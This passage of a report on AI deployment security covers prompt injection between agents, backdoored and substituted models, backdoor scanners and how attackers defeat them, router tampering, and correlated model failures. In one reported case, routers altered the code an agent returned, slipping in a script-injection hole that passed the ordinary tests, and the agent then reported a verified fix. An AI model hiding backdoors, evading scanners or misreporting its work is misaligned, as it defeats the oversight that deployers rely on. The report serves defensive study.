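The attacks that still worked on groups of CaMeL agents exploited the handover between agents. One agent copied untrusted text into its instructions for the next, whose planning model then treated the text as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data separately, after which no attack succeeded. Their average also covers models with very different results. Without protection, the attacks worked 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 and never on GPT-5.5, though stronger attacks might do better.

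CaMeL offers only partial protection against a backdoored model. If the trigger is a comment in a code file, the planning model never receives it. But the user's request could contain the trigger, such as a file path containing a company's name, and the planning model could then write the harmful action into the program. Luo and colleagues tested a corrupted plan by having a router insert an action into CaMeL's program, and the attack succeeded about half the time. A check like Muruaga's is more useful here because it treats the planning model as untrusted too.

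Even so, Muruaga's system let through 60.4% of a separate group of attacks, in which a single permitted action did the damage. In another test, leaving out one forbidden combination raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%. The system also does not account for what an agent did in earlier sessions, so an attacker can read a document in one session and send it in the next.

Much of the improvement in Jing's test came from the sandbox, which cut attack success from 30.8% to 7.7% when added to the other controls. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how such restrictions affect ordinary programming work. It gave 89 tasks to 12 combinations of model and agent software, first with full access and then with approved network connections only, mostly read-only files and no administrator rights. Every combination solved fewer tasks under the restrictions,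 with success rates falling by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points. The cost per task rose by 16% to 167%, and seven of the tasks became impossible. The agents discovered the restrictions only when commands failed, so a company that explained its rules to the agent might lose less.

### Protecting the supply of the model

A deployer can also control which model it uses. Using a fixed, dated version avoids unannounced changes such as the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but it also delays safety fixes. A deployer that spends a month testing each new version keeps the old version's known faults for that month. Fixing the version also doesn't remove a backdoor the model already has. Even when a deployer requests a specific version, a different model may answer. Davidovich and colleagues note that Anthropic's default for Claude Fable 5 is to let Opus 4.8 answer requests that its safety filters flag. A deployer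 that runs open weights can be more certain which model it is using by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file and checking it before each start.

A staged rollout takes much longer to reveal subtle faults than broken tool calls. Take the support chatbot whose undeserved refund promises rose from 2% to 3% of chats after an update. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs roughly

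n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / 0.01² ≈ 3,800

chats on each version. If it has 500 chats a day and splits them evenly, that takes about 15 days. In that time the new version makes about 38 more bad promises than the old one would have, and half the customers go without whatever the update fixed.

Signed responses would protect tool calls from tampering on the way back to the agent. Luo and colleagues built a system in which the provider's software signs only the parts of a response that the agent will execute. A small program beside the agent checks the signature before anything runs. Signing the whole response would cause false alarms, because legitimate routers often rearrange the formatting. The system rejected every altered response in their tests, accepted all 694 genuine ones in one check, and added about 3 milliseconds to responses that typically took 18 seconds.

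The main obstacle is that providers have to take part, and Liu and colleagues found no major provider that did. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) reports that Liu and colleagues also tried a filter on the agent's side that allowed only approved websites and software packages. It blocked every simple attack, but an attacker who knew about the filter got past it every time. Even with signatures, a router can still read and copy secrets, and a harmful command from a backdoored model would carry a valid signature.

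Confidential computing can keep a router's operator from reading the traffic. The processor sets aside a protected area, called an enclave, that even the machine's administrator can't read or change. It also produces a signed fingerprint of the program inside. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* describes a router that works this way, where the customer's software sends a request only if the fingerprint matches the one it expects. The protection adds about 6 milliseconds per request. The operator can still see the length and timing of messages, and the design assumes that the provider and the model can be trusted. A matching fingerprint shows only which program is running, so someone still has to check that the program is safe.

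A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers needs no outside router or host, so its prompts stay on those servers. It has to pay for hardware and specialist staff, and it becomes responsible for security updates that a host would otherwise handle. Self-hosting also doesn't remove any backdoor in the model's weights. VentureBeat describes a cheaper compromise, in which the company runs the agent's tools on its own systems and leaves the model with the provider. The company then controls what the tools can reach, but everything the model needs to read still goes to the provider.

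### Bad advice and flawed code

Isolation can't stop a model from giving wrong advice or writing flawed code that a person accepts. A legal assistant that overlooks a filing deadline can do serious harm without any tools. A coding agent has to edit code to be useful, and a sandbox that allows it to make repairs also allows it to introduce security holes.

Luo and colleagues showed how easily such a hole can pass the usual checks. They asked agents to fix real bugs in Django, a widely used framework for building websites, while a router altered some of the code the model sent back. In one case, the router replaced a line that made visitors' text safe to display with one that let visitors insert their own scripts into the page. All the ordinary tests still passed, and the agent reported a verified fix. Across 60 runs, the code failed a hidden security test 69.0% of the time, compared with 10.5%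 without tampering.

A backdoored model could write the same line itself, and signing the response would not protect against that. If a developer accepts the change, the flawed code runs on the company's web server, outside the agent's sandbox.

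## Testing and monitoring a model for inherited faults

A sandbox doesn't improve a model's advice or code, so a deployer still has to decide whether to rely on them. To decide, it needs to know whether it is running the model the provider released and whether that model behaves properly. For a downloaded model, cryptography can show almost beyond doubt that the file is the one the provider released, but no existing test can show that the model has no hidden faults.

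### Whether it is the right model

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. If a single weight changes, the hash is completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. A deployer can therefore check that its copy is unaltered by comparing its hash with the one the developer published. An attacker who replaces the file on a download site might also replace the published hash, so some developers sign the hash. *Sentry* (2025) describes how developers can use Sigstore, a system for signing software, to sign models and datasets. Sigstore also keeps a public log of signatures, so a developer can notice if somebody signs a file in its name.

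Adoption of model signing is patchy. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, and Red Hat ships a tool that can check a model's signature before a server loads it. But operators have to set up these checks by hand.

An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as the base model, the datasets and the software. CycloneDX, a standard for such lists, has a version for machine learning. There seem to be no good figures on how many models come with one.

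Many businesses run a compressed copy of a model, with each weight stored in fewer bits. A third party often makes the copy, and the developer's signature does not cover it. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded compressed models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. None came with enough information for an outsider to recreate the file exactly from the original.

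That is not evidence of tampering. For four of the publishers' collections, Liu and Tsai worked out two missing settings and then recreated seven of eight files bit for bit. A third party could sign its compressed copy, but a dishonest one could also sign a copy with a backdoor. Even an exact recreation shows only that nobody tampered with the model during compression, because recompressing a backdoored original produces the same backdoored copy.

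*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that every change to a model requires a new hash and signature. A fine-tuner therefore has to sign its own version, and its customers have to trust its account of where the model came from.

### Checking a model through an API

Customers of a hosted model cannot hash its weights to check whether the model has changed. OpenAI returns a fingerprint with each response, which is meant to identify the system that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 observations of this fingerprint for six model names over two months. None of the names, including those of fixed, dated versions, kept a fingerprint stable enough to identify one system. A new fingerprint does not necessarily mean new weights, but a software change can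 also affect outputs. *API-TAIL* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which different serving software changed a model's outputs although the weights and settings stayed the same.

A customer who buys through a reseller can compare the reseller's model with the official one. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this with obscure factual questions. It keeps the questions that the official model answers the same way every time, even if the answer is wrong, because other models are less likely to make the same mistakes. In tests on 16 hosted models, the method caught all 155 substitutions by a model in the same or a lower price tier, with no false alarms in 16 controls. Once the questions are ready, checking a service that claims to offer GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67. In a field check of 28 resold models, seven gave answers inconsistent with the official versions.

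*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest reseller could try to recognise test questions and send only those to the real model. Fang and colleagues make this harder by using ordinary-looking questions that the customer can replace. But their test only checks which model is answering. A backdoored copy of the right model would probably pass, since it would know the same facts and make the same mistakes.

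### How backdoor scanners work

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026) presents one of the most practical scanners for backdoors, developed by Microsoft researchers. The scanner works because backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. It prompts the model 510 times with different settings, each time giving it only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. It then looks for strings that recur in the output, since one of them may be the trigger that activates the backdoor.

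The scanner places each candidate string x in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a score,

L(x) = γ L_attention + δ L_entropy + ζ L_divergence,

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. The attention term is low if the model processes the rest of the prompt almost independently of x. The entropy term is low if x makes the output less random, and the divergence term is low if x makes the model's normal answer improbable. A real trigger tends to do all of this, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

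One scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six that made it write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with such a small sample, the true rate could be as high as about 21%. Even a low rate matters when backdoors are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 models on a sharing site has a backdoor, and the scanner finds 88% of them with a false alarm rate of 1%. Among 100,000 models, it would flag 88 backdoored ones and 999 clean ones. The scanner reports a suspected trigger for each model it flags, so a reviewer can check the result by trying the trigger.

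Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model available only through an API. It also works best on backdoors with a fixed response. The credential-stealing backdoor that Zhan and colleagues planted in coding agents might be harder to find, because the agent's command can vary with the task.

Other scanners avoid relying on memorisation. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found little sign of memorisation in a backdoor they had trained themselves. They take a second, clean model and train it to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. For any new prompt x, they add up the differences over all layers l:

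s(x) = Σ_l ‖h_l(x, clean model) − h_l(x, suspect)‖,

where h_l is the activity at layer l. The clean model never sees the trigger during this training, so it doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, and the two models differ most on prompts close to the trigger. A tester then reads the prompts with the highest scores and looks for a common theme.

One of their models recited a villain's lines whenever a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. On a scale where a perfect ranking of the relevant prompts scores 1, ranking by s(x) scored 0.48 for this model, compared with 0.18 for a random order. A variant that compares only the direction of the activity, not its size, scored 0.78. For a model triggered by an arbitrary string, both versions scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The researchers deliberately included some prompts close to the triggers because they expected any large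 collection to contain some, but a tester with a less suitable collection might find nothing.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the tester knows what bad behaviour to look for but not what triggers it. Their simplest method tries about 24,000 tokens one at a time on about 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the behaviour appears. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings, while three more sophisticated searches never found it.

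That result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had added the trigger to the list of candidates. In one model, 97% of random tokens also produced the bad behaviour, so it meant little that the trigger ranked first. An API customer could in principle use the method, since it needs only outputs, but it takes 3.6 million requests. Trying every pair of tokens would involve 576 million candidates.

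Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searches for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. The method subtracts the weights of the clean base model from those of the fine-tuned one and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Every fine-tuning of the same base tends to affect the same tokens, so Khilar compares each token's score with its scores in about five clean fine-tuned models:

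z(token) = (score in suspect − average score in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models.

For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked highest of 49,152 tokens. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models.

An attacker who knows about this test can defeat it. Khilar trained eight models with an added penalty on the score that the test uses. The test missed the trigger in all eight, and the backdoor still worked every time. The test also does not help a company that downloads a base model with a backdoor already in it, because the company has no clean version to subtract.

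| Method | What the tester needs | Parameters | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Model files | 0.27–14 billion | 41 of 47 | None in 13 clean models |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Internal activity and a clean second model | Mostly 7 billion | Related prompts ranked above chance | Gives a ranking, not a verdict |
| Hughes and colleagues, token look-up | Outputs and a known bad behaviour | 1–70 billion | Trigger first in 14 of 28 settings | Frequent in some models |
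| Khilar | Weights, the clean base and about five clean fine-tuned models | About 0.4 billion | 14 of 14 | None in 6 clean models, after rescaling |

### How much a clean scan is worth

A scan that finds no backdoors should reassure a deployer only a little, especially if the model is large. TrojAI was a multi-year programme on hidden backdoors run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), found that analysing weights works best on small models and much less well on large, complex ones. Searching for the trigger that activates a backdoor worked better but took far more computing power. The report describes backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem.

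Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad action to the situation that triggers it. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Khilar cites proofs that an attacker who constructs the weights of certain networks directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient test. Those proofs may not apply to backdoors installed through poisoned training data, which is the more likely route for an outsider.

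A scanner can also find a trigger that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues report that models sometimes learn false shortcuts from ordinary data, and that an attacker could exploit these in the same way as planted triggers. For a deployer, the repair may be similar whether or not anyone intended the fault.

### Finding a trait nobody has named

Subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from unrelated data, seems even harder to test for because the company may not know which trait to look for. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that makes such testing possible in some cases. The tester fine-tunes separate copies of the same base model on datasets that one teacher generated for different tasks, such as summarising news and completing code. Each task teaches different skills, but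 the teacher's trait should change the weights in much the same way each time.

Let Δ̄ be the average change in the weights and S the matrix that describes how the changes vary between tasks. The estimated direction of the trait is

û = S⁻¹ Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹ Δ̄‖.

Dividing the average change in the weights by its variance across datasets favours consistent changes over large ones. Suppose three datasets move the weights by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 along the trait's direction and by 2, 8 and 8 along a skill's direction. The skill has the larger average, 6 against 1, but dividing by the variance gives 150 for the trait and 0.75 for the skill.

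The researchers tested this on ten tasks with teacher models that preferred particular animals. They estimated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from the model trained on the tenth, which suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance. To find out what the trait was, they moved the weights much further along the same direction. The model then began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as "What is the capital of France?"

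The method always produces some direction, even if there is no trait, so someone has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues used only one model, with 7 billion parameters, one way of fine-tuning it, and harmless preferences. They did not test traits that appear only in certain situations. A company also needs the base model's weights and several datasets from the same teacher, so the method suits companies that fine-tune open-weight models, but API customers cannot use it.

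### Watching a model in use

Deployers can catch some faults with a private set of tests built from their own product's prompts and output formats. Running the same set every day makes sudden changes easy to see. But with 1,000 test outputs from each version, the rate of bad answers must rise from 1% to about 2.7% before a deployer has an 80% chance of noticing the change.

Comparing a model's outputs with a second model's can reveal faults that the tests don't cover. The deployer sends the same request to both models and reviews cases where they disagree on something important, such as the recipient of a payment. This doubles the cost, so it makes most sense for risky actions. It also misses faults that both models share.

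A monitor can instead compare a model with its own normal behaviour. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that measures how far the meaning of a model's answers moves from a normal baseline and checks its replies to questions with known answers. The system caught 85% of backdoored responses with no false alarms, in under a second per request. The researchers tested it on only one 8-billion-parameter model with a known backdoor, so the result may not hold for subtler backdoors.

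A log of an agent's tool calls is more useful for monitoring than a sample of its answers. If one input in 100,000 contains a backdoor's trigger, a random sample of 1,000 answers has only a 1% chance of including a response to such an input. A simple rule can check every tool call, for example by looking for commands that send data to a new address. The log should record the full command, the time, the model version and what the agent had just read, and it should be stored where the agent can't edit it.

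The Dragos researchers used planted secrets to catch thieves at hosting firms. A deployer can use them inside its own company by putting a fake cloud key among the files its agent can read. If anyone tries to use the key, something has leaked. A filter can also look for the key in outgoing traffic, although an agent that encodes the data could get past it. Planted secrets produce few false alarms, but they detect only theft.

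The evidence for many such safeguards is thin. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and recorded 660 cases in which a source linked a safeguard to an attack. Only 278 of these cases involved a direct assessment of the safeguard against that attack.

### Why small changes are hard to see

Suppose an update raises the share of bad outputs from 1.0% to 1.2%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a deployer needs about

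n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.010 × 0.990 + 0.012 × 0.988) / 0.002² ≈ 43,000

graded outputs from each version. A company that splits 500 chats a day evenly between the versions would need about 170 days. If a person took one minute to grade each output, the grading would take roughly 1,400 hours.

A grading model would be cheaper, but its mistakes increase the number of outputs needed. If it catches 90% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 2% of good ones, it is right about 98% of the time, but the measured rates become 2.88% and 3.06%. Because the gap between the rates is smaller and the random variation is larger, the company needs about 146,000 outputs from each version, more than three times as many as it would need if the grader made no mistakes.

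Most deployers can't do this alone, but 100 of them could each grade 430 outputs from each version and share the results. Each company should compare the new version with the old one in its own product, because a legal assistant and a support chatbot have different normal rates. Ideally it would assign requests to the two versions at random, because otherwise the effects of a busy holiday week could be mistaken for a fault in the model.

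The overall rate can also hide a serious problem at a few companies. If 5% of deployers see bad outputs rise from 1% to 5% and the others see no change, the overall rate again rises from 1.0% to 1.2%. This could happen with the misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found, because it appeared mainly when the model had to answer in a particular format. An affected company could detect the rise in its own outputs by checking about 280 from each version.

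But if 100 companies each run that test, about five will get a false alarm even when nothing has changed. Dividing the 5% threshold by 100 solves this but raises the requirement to about 670 outputs per version. A pool could set such a threshold for everyone, then check whether the companies with alarms use the same host or answer format.

### Who could pool the results

Each company in a pool could report, for both versions, how many outputs it graded and how many were bad. It wouldn't have to share customers' conversations. The companies would need a common definition of a bad output, and probably some common test prompts, which they should keep from the provider so that it can't train on them.

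Even these counts are sensitive because they show how often a product fails, but companies can hide them with cryptography. Each pair of companies agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts. Every report then looks random, but the random numbers cancel out in the total. The method also hides which companies have a problem, so a pool would do better to compute separate totals for groups with similar products.

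The provider is the obvious candidate to run a pool because it already handles all the traffic, but it has a commercial interest in the result. In 2025, customers also noticed Anthropic's faults before the company's own tests detected them. A router can compare several providers, but it earns money from them and would have to examine its customers' requests. An industry association or a public testing body would be more independent, but companies would have to be willing to send it data.

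No pool of this kind seems to exist yet for model behaviour, though Downdetector does something similar for outages. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that several promising defences depend on cooperation between institutions that current arrangements don't provide. Persuading competitors to grade outputs in the same way and report bad results promptly would be harder than working out the statistics.

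### Tracing a fault after an incident

When a provider discovers a fault, deployers need details they can match with their own records. A general statement that "some users" had problems is of little use to them.

| What the provider should report | What a deployer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Exact versions, hosts and regions, with start and end times | Find the affected requests in its logs |
| The share of requests affected | Estimate how many outputs were bad |
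| The trigger, or examples that reproduce the fault | Test its own copies and fine-tuned versions |
| What the fault could make an agent do | Replace stolen passwords and review its actions |
| Whether tuned versions or training data from the model may be affected | Decide which other models to test |
| An identifier for the corrected version | Confirm that it has the repair |

Security flaws in ordinary software can be listed in public records, each with a CVE identifier. A record lists the affected versions, so a company can check whether it runs one of them. Ristea and Mavroudis explain that this works because a released version stays the same. A hosted model can change from day to day under the same name, so a notice about a flaw in it needs exact times and a record of the configuration.

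Publishing a backdoor's trigger would let deployers test their models, but it would also let attackers use it. Before publishing, the provider could block the trigger on its own servers and privately warn the main hosting firms. The provider couldn't keep the trigger secret for long if thousands of companies needed it, and some companies running downloaded copies would hear about it late.

Tracing affected models is easy only for exact copies, which have the same hash. Fine-tuning changes the hash, so each new model needs a record of its parent. For a distilled model, the record should also include the teacher. A company can then follow these records from the faulty model to every model descended from it, and then to the agents that use those models.

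Suppose a company fine-tunes a faulty base model, a second company trains a small model on its outputs, and a third builds an agent on the small model. All three should test their systems, but their risks differ. The fine-tuned model may well have kept the fault, since ordinary training often leaves backdoors in place. The small model is less likely to have picked up a hidden trait if it started from a different base model.

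One missing record leaves the chain incomplete, so if companies record each link 80% of the time, a chain of four links is complete only 41% of the time. Such gaps exist in practice. For example, users connected Cursor's Composer 2 with Kimi before the connection appeared in any published record.

Replacing the model doesn't undo what an agent has already done. A company that labels each code change with the model version that wrote it can quickly list the changes to review. Without those labels, the company has to check everything the agent wrote while the fault was present, including code that people have since edited or copied into other products.

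## Whether using several models makes failures independent

A company that can't prove its model is sound might use two models from different developers and hope they won't fail together. How much this helps depends on how correlated their failures are, and the correlation can be substantial even for models from rival companies.

### What correlation does to a pair of models

Suppose each of two models fails with probability p, and let r be the correlation between their failures. At r = 0 they fail independently, and at r = 1 they always fail together. By definition,

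r = [P(both fail) − p²] / [p (1 − p)],

which gives

P(both fail) = p² + r p (1 − p).

With p at 1% and r at 0.3, both models fail at the same time about 0.31% of the time. That is about 31 times the 0.01% that independence would give, but less than a third of the 1% for a single model. The second model prevents about 69% of failures, compared with 99% with independent failures.

The same correlation makes a fallback less useful. When the main model fails, the chance that the fallback fails too is p + r (1 − p), or about 31%. The fallback therefore works only 69% of the time when the company needs it, although it works 99% of the time overall.

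A company can't work out r from each supplier's reliability figures. It needs to know how often both suppliers fail on the same request or in the same hour, and these joint failures are rare. In this example, 1,000 test requests would produce only about three.

### Why separately built systems make the same mistakes

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a well-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, without working together. The researchers ran every version on a million inputs. Most versions were very reliable, but on 1,255 inputs at least two of them failed, far more than would be expected if the failures were independent. The programmers tended to make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

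Differences in difficulty are enough to produce a correlation. Suppose two models never fail on 90% of requests, and each fails half the time, independently, on the other 10%. Each model then fails on 5% of all requests, and both fail on 2.5%, ten times what independence would give. The correlation is

(0.025 − 0.05²) / (0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.47,

although neither model has anything in common with the other except the questions.

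Language models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, against an expected 13%. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

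Models from the same developer agreed more often, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after controlling for the developer. Errors in the answer key may explain part of this similarity, since two models that both give the right answer would then both be marked wrong. If the pattern is real, a company that buys the best model from each of two leading developers may get less diversity than it expects.

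The 60% figure is how likely the two models' answers are to match when both are wrong, which matters to anyone who relies on disagreement to reveal mistakes. It isn't a value of r, because it doesn't measure how often both are wrong.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) does give correlations between models' errors, which were 0.74 to 0.82 for each pair among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The models estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and some of those outcomes may have been in their training data. The correlations also can't go straight into the formula, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the shared outcome makes errors correlate even when the forecasts are independent. For example, if two forecasters independently guess probabilities around 50% for coin tosses, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their errors have a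 correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86.

Copies of one model add very little to each other. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), copies of the same model answered 50 forecasting questions, and whether one copy was wrong had a correlation of 0.68 with whether another was. With n forecasters and an average correlation ρ, the number of independent forecasters that would be equally useful is

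n / [1 + (n − 1) ρ].

Ten copies were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error.

There may be no single correct value of r for a pair of models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that any measurement depends on what counts as independence, and on which models and questions the researcher includes. In the example with easy and difficult requests, the correlation is 0.47 across all requests and zero among the difficult ones. A deployer should measure the correlation on its own traffic, since that is where joint failures would do harm.

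### Whether a shared foundation model makes products fail alike

Two products can also run on the same foundation model after separate fine-tuning. It seems obvious that they would make the same mistakes, but the evidence is mixed. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measured how often every system fails the same person, divided by how often that would happen if the systems failed independently. For two systems with the same failure rate, this ratio is

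P(both fail) / p² = 1 + r (1 − p) / p,

which comes to about 31 in the example above.

The first experiment tested the effect of shared training data, using records on German borrowers and American census respondents. Classifiers for different tasks were trained either all on the same people's records or each on records of different people drawn from the same population. Sharing records generally made the classifiers fail the same people more often, though not in every case. Their error rates were nearly identical in both setups, so a company that looked only at accuracy would have missed the difference.

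The results for shared models were less consistent. The researchers built classifiers to detect earrings or necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some started from CLIP, a foundation model for images, and others were trained only on the celebrity photographs. The classifiers without a foundation model were the most likely to fail on the same people. The researchers suspect that CLIP's much broader training kept the classifiers built on it from picking up peculiarities of the small dataset.

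The number of shared failures also depends on how developers adapt the model. Training only a new final layer on top of CLIP or the language model RoBERTa produced more shared failures than fine-tuning all the weights. But with RoBERTa, a method that left 99.92% of the weights unchanged produced about as many shared failures as full fine-tuning, so the number of shared weights is a poor predictor of how many failures will be shared.

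These were small models making ordinary errors. A backdoor is different because its creator can design it to survive fine-tuning. Two fine-tuned products might make different ordinary errors and still react to the same trigger.

### Applicants rejected by every employer

Shared suppliers can also affect people who deal with many deployers, such as job applicants. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied roughly 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a vendor that recommends some applicants based on how they play online games. The vendor trained its models for particular clients, using the game results of people already doing the job. Several positions could share a model, and 42 models served more than one employer.

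Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation, and of those who applied for ten, 4% got none. If each position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. The study's own comparison, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, also shows more people rejected everywhere than would be expected if rejections were independent.

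The models were far from identical, however. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. In a more realistic simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent.

It is harder to show that the common vendor caused the pattern. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, where rejections by different companies were close to independent. But the experiment's designers had made the applicants about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ways that any recruiter might notice, so some would be rejected everywhere even if every employer used a different system. In addition, pymetrics reused an applicant's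 game results for up to 330 days, so one bad session could count against them repeatedly.

Using different language models might not make failures independent. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen applicants independently. Some of those applicants may have got no interviews because they were unsuited to the job.

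### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse choices

Sharing an algorithm can do harm even when the algorithm works as intended. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, with the order in which they hire chosen at random. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own judgement or an algorithm available to both, then hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's judgement, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

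Their theorem needs two conditions. Let π and σ be independent rankings of equal accuracy, and let π₁ and π₂ be the values of the candidates that π puts in first and second place. One condition is that

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0.

One condition is that when the rankings disagree about who is best, the top choice in either ranking is still worth more on average than that ranking's second choice. The other is that whoever hires last does better if the rival before them used a less accurate ranking.

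Under these conditions, however good the firms' own judgement is, there is some level of accuracy for the algorithm at which each firm gains by using it, whatever the other does. At that level, both firms would still be better off if neither used it. The effect is similar to Braess's paradox in traffic, in which a new road slows everybody's journey.

This is because a firm that hires last with the same ranking as its rival has to take one of its lower choices, whereas with an independent ranking it can reassess the remaining candidates. To prove the theorem, Kleinberg and Raghavan set the algorithm's accuracy at the level where a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would do equally well with the algorithm or its own judgement. If the rival also used its own judgement, the firm would face weaker competition and do better still with its own judgement. Both firms are therefore worse off when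 both use the algorithm than when both use their own judgement, and this remains true if the algorithm is slightly more accurate.

In a small example, three candidates are worth 1, 0.5 and 0. A firm's own judgement ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each pair in the wrong order reduces a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. The table gives the average value of the candidate a firm hires.

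| The firm uses | Rival uses its own judgement | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own judgement | 0.621 | 0.614 |
| The algorithm | 0.638 | 0.618 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it and get 0.618 each. If both had relied on their own judgement, each would have got 0.621. The loss is only about 0.5%, and it disappears if the algorithm finds the best candidate more than about 60.5% of the time.

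Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the Mallows model always meets their conditions, but some other models of ranking errors do not. In the Plackett–Luce model, which builds a ranking by drawing one candidate at a time, sharing a ranking with a rival makes no difference. With 15 candidates and a certain distribution of errors, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its rival.

The harm may also be small. One of their examples has a loss of about 4%, though they also construct cases in which total value goes from positive to negative. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. In the simulations by Kim and colleagues, employers as a group did best with each developer's latest model. Those models made more similar errors than randomly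 chosen ones, but their greater accuracy outweighed this. Employers did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model.

The theorem applies to businesses that compete for the same limited things, such as employees, borrowers or investments. Two shops whose chatbots answer questions about deliveries don't take anything from each other by using the same model.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

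Separate providers can fail together because of the infrastructure behind their models. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. Outages are common, but Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that it was unusual for all three to go down at once.

The companies gave different explanations, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). OpenAI blamed a routing error that began at 7:43 Pacific time and said it had applied a fix by 8:17, though its status page later recorded more errors. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue whose effects ended by 9:16. Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, confirmed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners".

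That apology shows that other organisations depended on the Memphis centre, but nobody has publicly confirmed that it caused the outages at Anthropic or OpenAI. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the outages overlapped by coincidence or because of a hidden shared dependency.

A rough calculation shows why coincidence is hard to rule out. Suppose each provider has 80 one-hour outages a year, which is close to what 99.05% availability implies. If they happen independently at random times, the number of times per year that all three are down at once is about

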